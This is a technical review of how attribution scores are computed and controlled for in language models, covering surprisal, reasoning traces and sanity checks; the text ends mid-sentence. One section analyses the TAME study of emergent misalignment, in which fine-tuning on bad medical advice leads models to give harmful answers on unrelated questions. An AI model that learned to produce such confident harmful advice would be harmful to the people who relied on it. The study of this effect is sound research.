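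How a word's token scores are combined can change a comparison considerably. If a word has three tokens with scores of +3, −1 and +1, averaging the scores gives 1, adding them gives 3, and adding their absolute values gives 5.

Raw enrichment also depends on whether the researcher counts words or tokens. Suppose a hint has 10 words and 20 tokens, in a prompt of 300 words and 400 tokens, and holds 15% of the mass. Its raw enrichment is 3.0 by tokens and 4.5 by words. A control sentence with the same mass and 20 tokens, but 18 words, would also have a raw enrichment of 3.0 by tokens, but only 2.5 by words.

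### Why unlikely tokens have large gradients in training

Surprisal is different from rarity. A rare drug name may be easy to predict after its first mention, while a common word such as "fine" can be very unexpected in a warning about chest pain.

For a token that the model is predicting, there is a mathematical reason why surprisal affects the gradient. Let $y$ be the token and $p_k$ the model's probability for each token $k$ in its vocabulary. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit $z_k$ is

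$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k} = \mathbb{1}[k = y] - p_k$$

where the first term is one for the token itself and zero for all others. The entry for $y$ is $1 - p_y$, and the other entries add up to $-(1 - p_y)$. The length of the whole gradient is therefore between $1 - p_y$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)$. A token with a probability of 0.10 has a gradient of at least 0.90, while one with a probability of 0.99 has at most 0.014.

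Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extend these bounds to every layer of the network, with constants that depend on the layers. They trained a Qwen model on logic puzzles using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, and measured gradients roughly proportional to $1 - p_y$. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes the same imbalance when a model learns to imitate fixed responses.

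This result concerns the tokens the model predicts, so it doesn't apply directly to the tokens of a hint. When a researcher explains a single answer token, the factor $1 - p_y$ is the same for every token in the prompt, so it cancels when the researcher converts the scores to shares. It doesn't cancel when the researcher explains a whole response by adding up log-probabilities. Unexpected words in the response then contribute more, and so do the parts of the prompt that influence them.

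### A fine-tuning effect attributed to training tokens

*TAME* scores tokens in training responses, so it does not locate where a model computes any one answer. It is relevant here because it tests an enrichment claim while controlling for surprisal, and the results differ between two models.

Its subject is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on flawed material in one field makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The study used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through fine-tuning on bad medical advice. It scored all 409,330 tokens in 6,849 of the training responses, using the change in each token's log-probability:

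$$s_i = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i)$$

A positive score means that fine-tuning made the token more likely. The score is closely related to a gradient but is not one. A second score, computed with only a quarter of the fine-tuning update applied, approximates the gradient in the direction of that update. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.81.

The mass, which counts only positive scores here, was concentrated in a small share of tokens. In Llama, the top 1% of tokens held 9.6% of it, the top 5% held 32.4%, and the top 10% held 50.5%. A Qwen model with the same kind of fine-tuning was similar, with 31.2% in the top 5%.

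The study then sorted the tokens into four groups. The "register" group is a hand-made list of confident words that includes "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". Its raw enrichment was 2.4 in Llama and 2.6 in Qwen. Medical terms were under-represented, by a factor of 6.6 in Llama and 5.1 in Qwen. *TAME* suggests that, at least in Llama, the harmful signal lies more in how confidently the responses express the advice than in their medical vocabulary.

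The word list does not separate tone from content very well. It includes "skip", "ignore", "unnecessary" and "not", which can be part of the bad advice itself. For example, "skip" is the mistake in "you can skip the second dose". Medical terms such as "dose" would appear in good advice too, so fine-tuning on bad advice should raise their probability less.

The scores also had a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal before fine-tuning, and the formula makes some correlation likely. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so

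$$s_i \le -\log p_{\text{before}}(y_i)$$

and the right-hand side is the token's surprisal. A token that already had a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. Any group of words that the original model found unexpected therefore has more room for high scores, whether or not the words convey certainty.

### Stratifying, residualising and centring

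Surprisal alone can produce an enrichment, even if the scores have nothing to do with tone. Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 of 1,000 tokens are predictable and 200 are surprising. Register words make up 24 of the predictable tokens (3%) and 26 of the surprising ones (13%), or 5% of all tokens. If the 100 highest-scoring tokens are all surprising, and scores among surprising tokens are unrelated to register, about 13 of the 100 will be register words. The enrichment is then 13% divided by 5%, or 2.6.

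Stratifying means making the comparison separately among tokens of similar surprisal. In the example, register words are 13% of the surprising tokens and 13% of the high scorers among them, so the enrichment falls to 1. *TAME* uses five equal groups, or quintiles. For a category $c$ and a quintile $q$, it calculates

$$E(c, q) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{top } 1\%,\, q)}{P(c \mid q)}$$

The numerator is the category's share of the high-scoring tokens in the quintile, and the denominator is its share of all tokens there.

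Tokens within a quintile can still differ in surprisal. Residualising is meant to remove the effect of these differences. It sorts the tokens into ten groups by surprisal, subtracts the group's average from each token's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, a score of 1.6 becomes 2. The residualised score measures how unusual a token's score is among tokens of similar surprisal.

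Centring subtracts a response's average score from the score of each of its tokens, which corrects for differences between whole responses. Fine-tuning may raise the probability of nearly every word in a response, for instance because the response's style is unlike the original model's. If that response has many register words, they will score highly along with everything else. After centring, a token that scored 1.5 in a response averaging 1.0 has a score of 0.5, and a token that scored 0.9 in a response averaging 0.2 has a score of 0.7, so the second token now ranks higher.

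The results for register words, from the least to the most surprising quintile, were as follows:

| Model and score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original score | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Llama, residualised | 1.76 | 1.07 | 1.88 | 2.33 | 1.99 | 1.88 |
| Llama, centred | 1.14 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.49 |
| Qwen, original score | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.10 |

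In Llama, most of the enrichment remains after stratifying. In Qwen, the median falls to 1.10, and to 0.77 after centring, which would mean that register words are under-represented in a typical quintile. Qwen had the higher raw figure, 2.6 against Llama's 2.4, so the raw figures could not be used to tell which result would hold up under the control.

The residualised row adds less support than it seems to, and it isn't a second independent control. Residualising doesn't change the order of the tokens within each of the ten groups. Each quintile consists of two of these groups, so within a quintile, residualising can only change how tokens in the lower half rank against tokens in the upper half. It is therefore unsurprising that the numbers are close to the original ones.

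The medians also obscure the fact that enrichment in Qwen is still 1.59 in the two most surprising quintiles. These tokens have the most room for high scores, but the median gives them no more weight than the predictable tokens, which have almost none. Some of the 1.59 could come from differences in surprisal within those quintiles, particularly the highest, which has no upper limit. The study gives no confidence intervals for these ratios, so it is unclear whether values such as 1.03 and 0.84 differ from 1. The evidence for a register effect in Qwen is weak, but it looks weaker from the median alone than from the full set of figures.

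### Masking the high-scoring tokens

*TAME* also tested whether high-scoring tokens matter by training new small Llama and Qwen models with the top 40% of tokens by score excluded from the loss. The models' input still included the full responses. A control run excluded a random 40% of tokens instead. Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of misaligned answers | Llama | Qwen |
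|---|---|---|
| No mask | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Masking the high-scoring tokens reduced misaligned answers 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen. The effect is large in both model families, but the exact factors are uncertain because the Qwen figure is based on one misaligned answer out of 800 and each condition had only one training run.

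The result is harder to interpret for register words. They are 5.3% of all tokens, so they can make up at most about 13% of the masked tokens. Because the mask removed mostly other tokens, the experiment cannot show whether the confident tone was responsible for the result.

The two masks also removed very different amounts of training signal. In Llama, the top 10% of tokens hold 50.5% of the mass and the next 30% must hold at least a third of the rest, so the top mask covered at least 67%, compared with about 40% for a random mask. The model may have avoided misalignment simply because it learned less from the bad advice. Its perplexity on unseen flawed responses, which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability, was 12.5 after training with the top mask and 6.3 after full training.

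*TAME* breaks this rise in perplexity down by type of token. Perplexity was 3.7 times as high with the top mask as with the random mask on register words, but only 1.3 times as high on medical terms. The model still learned the medical vocabulary, which is evidence against a general failure to learn. But medical terms rarely scored highly, so the top mask covered few of them, which partly explains the difference.

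Another possible explanation is that masking surprising tokens helps regardless of what they express. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) masked tokens that an existing model found unlikely and reports less damage to performance on tasks outside the training data, but it did not measure emergent misalignment. A random mask matched for surprisal would test this explanation, and *TAME* leaves that control to future work. To test the claim about tone, the researchers could also mask only register words and compare the result with masking an equal number of other tokens with the same surprisal and score.

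### Genre words in a film recommender

The second case concerns tokens in a model's input, so it is closer to the hint experiment. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) reproduces a system in which one language model summarises a user's reviews as a written profile and another predicts the user's rating of a film from that profile. If the second model relies on stated preferences, one might expect genre words such as "romance" or "crime" to have high attribution scores.

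On average, genre words in the profile received about half as much gradient attribution as all other words (a ratio of 0.546). No genre word was among the top 20 words, which included "widescreen", "however" and "cinematography".

Mamie and van den Bergh then repeated the analysis under three other conditions. The first kept the pretrained network but gave it an untrained output layer. The second used a network with random weights throughout. The third gave the fine-tuned model the same profiles with their words in random order.

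| Condition | Genre words ÷ other words | Rank correlation with fine-tuned model | Shared words in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.546 | – | – |
| Pretrained network, new output layer | 0.381 | 0.452 | 11 |
| Random weights | 1.169 | 0.229 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned model, shuffled words | 1.121 | 0.807 | 10 |

The correlation of 0.807 shows that most of the ranking depends on which words are in the profile rather than on how they form sentences. Rarer words also tended to score higher (the correlation between score and corpus frequency was −0.320). The correlation between score and the number of tokens per word, 0.212, was not statistically significant.

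Mamie and van den Bergh therefore treat the attribution figures as a description of what the attribution method produces, not as evidence of features the model learned in fine-tuning. This is sensible, because the pretrained network alone gives genre words an even lower share.

However, rarity explains only part of the pattern. A correlation of −0.320 corresponds to about 10% of the variation in ranks, and its reported p-value of 0.027 implies a sample of roughly 48 words. With so few words, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of word splitting. If the top-20 lists came from the same 48 words, two unrelated rankings would share about eight words by chance, so the overlap of 11 with the random network is not very informative. The low ratio for genre words disappears when the weights are random or the text is shuffled, so it seems to depend on pretrained knowledge and word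 order, which a control for word frequency alone would not capture.

The low score for genre words may be correct. When the researchers rewrote a profile to favour crime instead of romance, predicted ratings rose by 0.086 for crime films, 0.066 for action films and 0.059 for romances, and the differences between these increases could be due to chance. The model mostly used the profile to estimate how generously the user rates films. An attribution method that gave genre words a high score could have been more misleading.

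### When matching removes a real effect

A serious objection to controlling for surprisal is that it can cause what epidemiologists call over-matching. A hint may be surprising because it is informative. If a model gives answer B a high probability and the prompt contains "the answer is C", the letter C is surprising because it contradicts the model's prediction. A control sentence with equally surprising tokens may then cancel part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

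Suppose the hint holds 15% of the attribution mass, an ordinary control sentence holds 10%, and a control matched for surprisal holds 14%. Matched enrichment is then 1.5 with the ordinary control but about 1.07 with the surprisal-matched one. This could mean that surprising tokens get high scores regardless of their meaning, so the 1.5 was an artefact. It could also mean that the hint's message attracts attribution because it is surprising, so the 1.07 understates a real effect. We can't tell which explanation is right from the shares alone.

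The Qwen result in *TAME* has the same ambiguity. The original model had learned to be careful about medical advice, so it may have given "perfectly safe" a low probability because the phrase was inappropriate. In that case, comparing register words only with equally improbable tokens could remove some of the confident tone's effect. The study's explanation, that rarity accounts for most of the enrichment in Qwen, may be right, but the control alone does not establish it.

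How serious the objection is depends on how often surprising tokens carry useful information. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* cites evidence that rare words tend to carry more information, and *GMTS* (2026) reports that selecting tokens by gradient size improves the training of reasoning models. However, *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) found that, among common tokens in a model's mathematical answers, the least likely were mostly replaceable words such as "particular" and "location". The most likely included operators, brackets and variable names, where one mistake can make a solution wrong. Surprisal is therefore an unreliable sign of importance, and matching on it could remove mostly noise in one text and mostly content in another.

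*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that over-matching can make an effect look larger, although researchers often assume it can only make one look smaller. This can happen when the matched variable is a mediator, meaning a step through which the cause produces its effect. In the paper's simulated data, education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Education lowered the risk by reducing smoking, but raised it more in other ways. Adjusting for smoking removed this protective effect, so the estimate rose to 13 points.

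Something similar could happen with a hint. If a model gives less weight to implausible statements, a hint's message increases its influence, but its surprisal reduces that influence. Comparing the hint with an equally surprising control would then overstate the message's total effect.

Leaving out the match can be just as misleading. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* describes cases in which matching biases an estimate towards no effect, but not matching produces a larger bias in the other direction. The best reply to the objection is to report the enrichment with and without the match. If the two figures agree, surprisal probably isn't responsible for the result. If they differ, the true effect doesn't necessarily lie between them, since the bias can go either way.

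Matching on corpus frequency instead of surprisal partly avoids the problem. The letters B and C are about equally common in general text, so a frequency match keeps the surprise that comes from contradicting the model. It would still control for an unusual name or tag.

Interventions can settle questions that matching leaves open. If C and D are equally unlikely under the model, and changing the hint's letter from C to D changes the answer, surprisal cannot explain the change.

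In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used interventions to correct an impression created by token frequency. They gave five Pythia models a copying task with tokens from four frequency bands and searched for each band's circuit, a set of internal connections sufficient for the task. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, which suggested that the models process rare tokens differently. But connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Swapping internal values between bands also showed that the values were interchangeable.

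A negative result like this could also mean that the tests are not sensitive enough. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules that used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. Their study compares connections between components rather than token positions, so it does not show how frequency affects the attribution of a hint. But a researcher who finds that changing a hint has no effect needs the same kind of check, such as a question that the model can only answer from the hint.

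## Attribution across a long reasoning trace

Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer. They predict the final answer letter from the prompt and all of this text, and the most useful part is often the last sentence, which may already contain the answer. Attribution scores for the letter therefore tend to be high for the reasoning, even if the letter in the reasoning came from a hint.

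Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this with Qwen3-8B on questions that require finding several facts in a long text. They scored the final answer with AttnLRP, which passes the output's score backwards through the network layer by layer. The reasoning received about 80% of the attribution mass, rising to over 90% as it got longer. When they ranked only the input tokens, the top 10% contained 26% of the relevant tokens if the model answered directly, but less than 10% if it reasoned first. A random ranking would find 10%, so after reasoning the scores were useless for locating the source.

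The 90% is the reasoning's share of the attribution mass, not its enrichment, which also depends on its share of the tokens. If the reasoning makes up 90% of the tokens, its raw enrichment is 1.0, and if it makes up 10%, its raw enrichment is 9. We should also expect the reasoning's share of the mass to grow somewhat with its length, because a longer region has more tokens that can receive mass.

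### What the scores explain

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the score (such as a log-probability), what is held fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates it, and the tokens eligible for credit. Nguyen calls these five things an Attribution Contract and describes three common settings for models that write from left to right.

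| Setting | Output explained | Eligible for credit | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | One token | Prompt and earlier generated text | Nothing |
| Prompt-conditioned | One token | Prompt | Earlier generated text |
| Span-level | A whole generated passage | Prompt | The generated passage |

Text that is held fixed stays in the model's input, but the attribution method does not vary it and gives it no score.

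In Nguyen's experiment with factual questions, the answers had at most 16 tokens, yet in the local setting the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution mass on average, more than the question's 25%. When he held the generated tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the local one, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. Deleting the generated tokens from a local result and rescaling the rest therefore doesn't give the prompt-conditioned result.

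Nguyen's "self-attribution fallacy" is the mistake of reading a local result as if it showed how the prompt affected the answer. Suppose a prompt contains the hint "A student answered C", and the model writes "C seems the most plausible. So the answer is C." In the local setting, the final C might get 90% of its attribution from the reasoning, mostly from the earlier C, and 2% from the hint. This doesn't show that the model worked out the answer for itself, because the earlier C may have come from the hint.

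Making the reasoning ineligible for attribution isn't enough to fix this, because masking the hint hardly changes the probability of the final letter while the reasoning stays in place. For example, masking might lower the probability of C from 0.90 to 0.10 where the reasoning first commits to it, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 in the final answer. The log-probabilities fall by 2.20 and 0.01, so nearly all of the effect is at the earlier point.

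Explaining the whole response captures both effects, but a span-level score measures the hint's effect on everything the model wrote, including any mention of the hint. If the model writes "The student answered C, but the reaction releases oxygen, so the answer is B", masking the hint makes the words "the student answered C" much less probable. The hint then gets a high score for the whole response, even though the model rejected it.

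### Passing credit back

Another solution is to keep the final answer as the target and pass the credit that lands on the reasoning back to whatever produced the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* does this with a method called CAGE. An ordinary attribution method first scores everything that comes before each generated token or sentence. CAGE sets the negative scores to zero and rescales the others to add up to one. If $A$ is the table of these shares, the total credit over all routes is

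$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because credit can only pass to earlier text.

In this invented chain, the model writes two sentences and then its answer. Each row shows where the direct credit for one step goes.

| Step explained | Hint | Question | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | – |
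| Sentence 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | – |
| Answer | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Sentence 2 gets 0.10 from the hint directly and 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 through sentence 1, or 0.52 in total. The hint's total credit for the answer is therefore

$$0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.52 = 0.504$$

and the question gets the other 0.496. Judged by direct credit, the question looked four times as important as the hint, but after the credit passes back through the reasoning they are about equal.

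FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, follows the same idea but saves computation by explaining many tokens at once. It adds up the vectors of the target tokens and measures how much smaller the sum would be without a given source token's contribution. In an attention head, source token $j$ contributes $a_{ij} v_j$ to target token $i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ depends only on the source. Its contribution to a whole target span $S$ is

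$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$$

so the method computes the expensive vector $v_j$ once, however long the span is.

After scoring the answer, FlashTrace takes the reasoning as its next target and weights each token by the credit it has just received. If $w^{(k)}$ is the credit to the prompt in pass $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share that stayed in the reasoning, the final credit is

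$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0 w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1 w^{(2)} + \dots$$

Pan and colleagues use only one extra pass in their experiments. If the score for the combined sentences is a weighted average of their separate scores, this pass gives the hint in the invented chain 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.21 and the question 0.30. The other 0.49 stays with sentence 1 and is left out of the result. A second extra pass would distribute it and give the same totals as CAGE. Stopping after one pass understates the hint's score relative to the question's here because most of the hint's influence entered at the first sentence.

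*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from a model that reasons about images, where the relevant evidence was an officer's cap. Among 176 image patches, direct attribution ranked the cap 164th, following the strongest route ranked it 51st, and adding up all routes ranked it 2nd. This is one example chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows how much the ranking can depend on the number of routes counted.

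### What passing credit back cannot correct

The credit CAGE gives to the prompt adds up to one for every explained token, whether or not the prompt had much effect on that token. A 50% share for the hint is therefore not evidence that it had a large effect.

The calculation also multiplies two shares of credit without checking that they concern the same content. Suppose a reasoning sentence is "The student answered C, but 17 × 3 = 51, which is option B", and the model answers B. If the hint gets half the credit for this sentence and the sentence gets 70% of the credit for the answer, the hint gets 35% of the credit for B, even though the answer may have depended only on the arithmetic in the sentence. This problem is worst when the units are whole sentences, as in the experiments with CAGE. Setting negative scores to zero adds to the problem because it removes evidence that the hint opposed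 B. The paper describes CAGE as a simplified model of influence rather than a description of the model's computation.

Generic tokens can also keep ranking highly, because every pass uses an attribution method that may favour them. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but FlashTrace's top ten tokens included no image patches. Many were option letters, punctuation and words from the question.

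Finally, the credit totals for the prompt and the reasoning overlap because the same credit is counted at each place it passes through. In the invented chain, sentence 2 has a total of 0.70, sentence 1 has 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.69, and the prompt has 1, which add up to 2.39. The hint's total can meaningfully be compared with the question's, but not with the reasoning's.

Adding up all routes gives more credit to earlier text within the reasoning, as attention rollout does. If every generated token divided its credit equally among all earlier tokens, a reasoning token at position $j$ would receive $1/j$ in total. A token at position 200 would get five times the credit of one at position 1,000, regardless of content. Prompt tokens would all get the same credit under this assumption, so the bias does not affect a comparison between a hint and another sentence in the prompt.

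### Tests of accuracy and cost

CAGE improved most of the attribution methods it was tested with. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, and counted how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The gains were mostly for methods that remove or replace text. For integrated gradients on Qwen3-8B, the score was 0.580 with CAGE and 0.582 without it. In deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked sentences and measure how far the probability of the output falls, CAGE did better in all 80 reported comparisons, with average gains of 11% and 16% on two groups of data sets.

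However, each inserted sentence consisted only of the words "Unrelated sentence." This is shorter than the problem's real sentences, uses different vocabulary and contains no numbers, so an attribution method could avoid selecting it without distinguishing relevant facts from irrelevant ones. A plausible but irrelevant fact about the same people and objects would have been a better control.

Pan and colleagues measured what share of the relevant tokens their method, FlashTrace, ranked in the top 10% of input tokens. When the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace found 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, while the best alternatives found 17% to 25%. When the model only had to retrieve facts, FlashTrace's advantage was at most 9 percentage points. When the model had to look up eight facts by separate keys, FlashTrace found 7.5% of the relevant tokens, fewer than a random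 ranking would.

The deletion results on reasoning tasks were closer. Pan and colleagues removed input tokens in ranked order and averaged the normalised probability of the response across the deletions, so lower scores are better. On the MATH data set, FlashTrace scored 0.348 and the single-pass method it builds on scored 0.354. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, the scores were 0.128 and 0.146. The measured probability covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so a method can score well by finding the input that shaped the reasoning, even if that reasoning did not affect the answer.

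FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to explain a span of 5,000 generated tokens, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. A version that followed every reasoning token separately took 11.2 seconds per example on MoreHopQA, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace, but its deletion score of 0.116 was slightly better. CAGE needs a separate attribution for each generated token or sentence, so it requires more computation as the reasoning gets longer.

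Passing credit back may be unnecessary if the target is the whole response, since the prompt then gets direct credit for the reasoning. Liang and colleagues, who score the whole response, ran their method on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released. On Qwen3-8B, it had better deletion scores than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, including 0.232 on MATH and 0.070 on MoreHopQA. It did worse on the three tasks that asked for several facts by separate keys.

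### Blocking spans of the reasoning

The methods so far attribute the answer to parts of the prompt. In *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, Chang (2026) instead examines which parts of the reasoning influence later parts. The method selects eight "pivots" in each trace, at positions where the model is uncertain about the next token or where its predictions before and after differ. It divides the reasoning into chunks of 16 tokens and, at each pivot, blocks attention to one earlier chunk at a time without changing the text. A chunk's score reflects how far blocking it moves the model's log-probabilities along the direction from the first pivot to the last.

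This intervention removes only the pivot's direct access to the chunk. The pivot can still attend to later tokens, which may already contain the same information. Chang also excludes the prompt from the pivots, the blocking and the scores, so the results cannot show whether a hint mattered more than the reasoning.

In four small reasoning models on 24 mathematics problems, the top 5% of chunks accounted for 23% to 28% of the total absolute score. The median Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all chunks score equally and close to 1 if one chunk accounts for the whole total, was between 0.50 and 0.58. Chang concludes that influence is moderately concentrated, but any set of unequal scores is concentrated to some degree. Pure noise from a normal distribution around zero would give the top 5% about 15% of the total and a Gini coefficient of about 0.41. The measured values are higher, but noise with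 a heavier tail could also exceed these levels, so a comparison with scores from an uninformative intervention would be more convincing.

Closeness to a pivot also contributes to a chunk's score. Chunks next to a pivot had average scores 2.1 to 3.2 times those of chunks at least five places away. The ranking also depends on how many pivots the researcher chooses. In the one model Chang tested for this, the rankings from four and eight pivots had a median correlation of only 0.34.

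Chang's main control swaps the span associated with each pivot for a random span of the reasoning. The pivots are the same in both conditions, so the comparison does not test whether they are real decision points, although the paper describes the result as an advantage of "learned pivots". The figures below are the median sizes of the effect at the pivots.

| Model | Associated span | Random span | Ratio |
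|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.086 | 0.907 | 1.20 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 1.065 | 1.026 | 1.04 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 1.089 | 0.926 | 1.18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.290 | 1.208 | 1.07 |

The ratio is a form of matched enrichment that uses the effect of an intervention instead of attribution mass. The random spans had 84% to 96% of the effect of the associated spans. A larger study used a related measure on 500 problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The associated spans had the larger effect in 355 problems, with a median difference of 0.409 (95% interval 0.354 to 0.453). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the control leaves several possible explanations for it.

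"Matched" here means that the two spans have the same length and are tested with the same pivots and blocking procedure. Chang does not match them for distance from the pivot, punctuation, numbers, surprisal or position within a sentence. Distance is the most serious omission because it strongly affects the chunk scores. The control spans were placed at random, so Chang cannot rule out closeness as an explanation by claiming that random spans at the same distance had smaller effects. The sampling rule also draws from all of the reasoning, so unless the study restricted it further, some control spans came after the pivot, where blocking them could not have had any effect.

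Another experiment in the same paper controls better for position. Chang altered the embeddings of either the highest-scoring chunk or random chunks from the same quarter of the trace, then measured the log-probability of the correct answer. In 19 examples with stable answers, altering the top chunk lowered the log-probability by a median of 0.34 more than altering random chunks did (95% interval 0.03 to 1.19), and it had the larger effect in 74% of the examples. But this result came from the best of several combinations of settings. The chunks' positions could also still differ a great deal, since a quarter of a 2,000-token trace is 500 tokens.

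### Resampling the reasoning

Holding the later text fixed can hide a sentence's importance if that sentence determines what the model writes next. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore had the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only those whose new sentence differed enough in meaning from the original, as measured by a separate language model. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets' distributions of final answers.

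The researchers ran this analysis on 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effects. When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations mattered most. A calculation can change the model's immediate answer even if an earlier plan made that calculation almost inevitable. Neither ranking is wrong, since they measure different effects.

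The replacement sentence is a good control in that it has the same starting position and preceding text as the original and is a plausible continuation under the model. But it may differ in length or function, so a long calculation might be compared with a short expression of doubt. If the model nearly always writes the same sentence at some point, few of the 100 alternatives will pass the test for different meaning, and the estimate will be noisy. Two samples of answers also differ by chance, so a researcher should compare two sets of continuations from the same point to see how large a difference arises when the sentence is not replaced.

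Bogdan and colleagues compared these resampling effects with two measures from inside the model. The first was the attention a sentence received from 16 heads that concentrate on particular sentences, which had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the sentence's effect on later text. The 16 heads tended to attend to the same sentences (a correlation of 0.60), but so did randomly selected heads (0.45), so much of the overlap may come from properties such as position that affect all heads. The second measure was the change in later predictions when all attention to a sentence was blocked. It correlated with the resampling effects at 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. These correlations are too low for either measure to replace resampling.

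### Which regions can be compared

Saying that an answer came from the hint rather than the reasoning treats the two as competing sources, but the hint may have affected the answer through the reasoning. The valid comparison depends on what the claim is about.

| Target | Valid comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Final letter, all earlier text eligible | Reasoning passages at a similar distance from the answer | Direct effect on the last prediction |
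| Final letter, reasoning fixed | Hint and control sentence | What the hint adds once the reasoning is there |
| First letter the reasoning commits to, earlier text fixed | Hint and control sentence | Whether the hint moved the model towards that letter |
| Whole response, text fixed | Hint and control sentence | Effect on all the wording, including mentions of the hint |
| Final letter, credit passed back | Hint, question and control sentence | Division of credit within the prompt |
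| New answers after a change to the text | A region and its replacement | Total effect on the answer, including through new reasoning |

The control sentence must be in the prompt, with the same form as the hint and a similar position. The question can't serve as the control because it usually differs from the hint in length and format, and the model needs it to give a sensible answer. Comparing the hint with the question shows how credit is divided between them, but not whether the hint received more credit than another sentence would.

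To compare the sizes of their effects, a researcher could adapt a calculation that Yuan and colleagues use for images and text. They mask each part alone and both together, and measure the fall $D$ in the log-probability of the response. For a hint $H$ and a question $Q$, the hint's part of the joint effect would be

$$\phi_H = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_H + D_{HQ} - D_Q)$$

If masking the hint lowers the log-probability by 3, masking the question lowers it by 10, and masking both lowers it by 11, then the hint's part is 2 and the question's is 9. Both numbers would be close to zero if neither region affected the response, whereas shares of attribution mass would not.

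## Known answer regions and random baselines

Researchers can test an attribution method on inputs where they already know which region matters, such as the passage containing the facts needed to answer a question. If the method ranks that region highly, it may have detected the model's reliance on it. However, the region may also be easy to find without looking at the model, for example because it comes first or contains unusual words. The test is therefore informative only if the method beats a simple rule that ignores the model.

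### Saliency sanity checks

An early version of this comparison comes from research on image classifiers. A saliency map is a picture showing the attribution score of each pixel in an image. These maps often outline the object in a photograph, which makes them look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the classifier has learned.

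In one test, they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the original ones. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new classifier until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This classifier could not have learned any real relationship between images and labels. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change in both tests.

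Maps of plain gradients changed as the network's weights became random, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the scores' signs. The rank correlation between signed scores and the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but maps of absolute scores stayed similar to the original even after several more layers were randomized. This is a problem for enrichment claims based on absolute scores.

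The similarity remains because both methods multiply the gradient by the input, and the input is the same in both networks. A short calculation gives the equivalent for text. Suppose the gradient at each token consists of independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The token's gradient times input score $s_j$ is then zero on average, but its expected absolute value is

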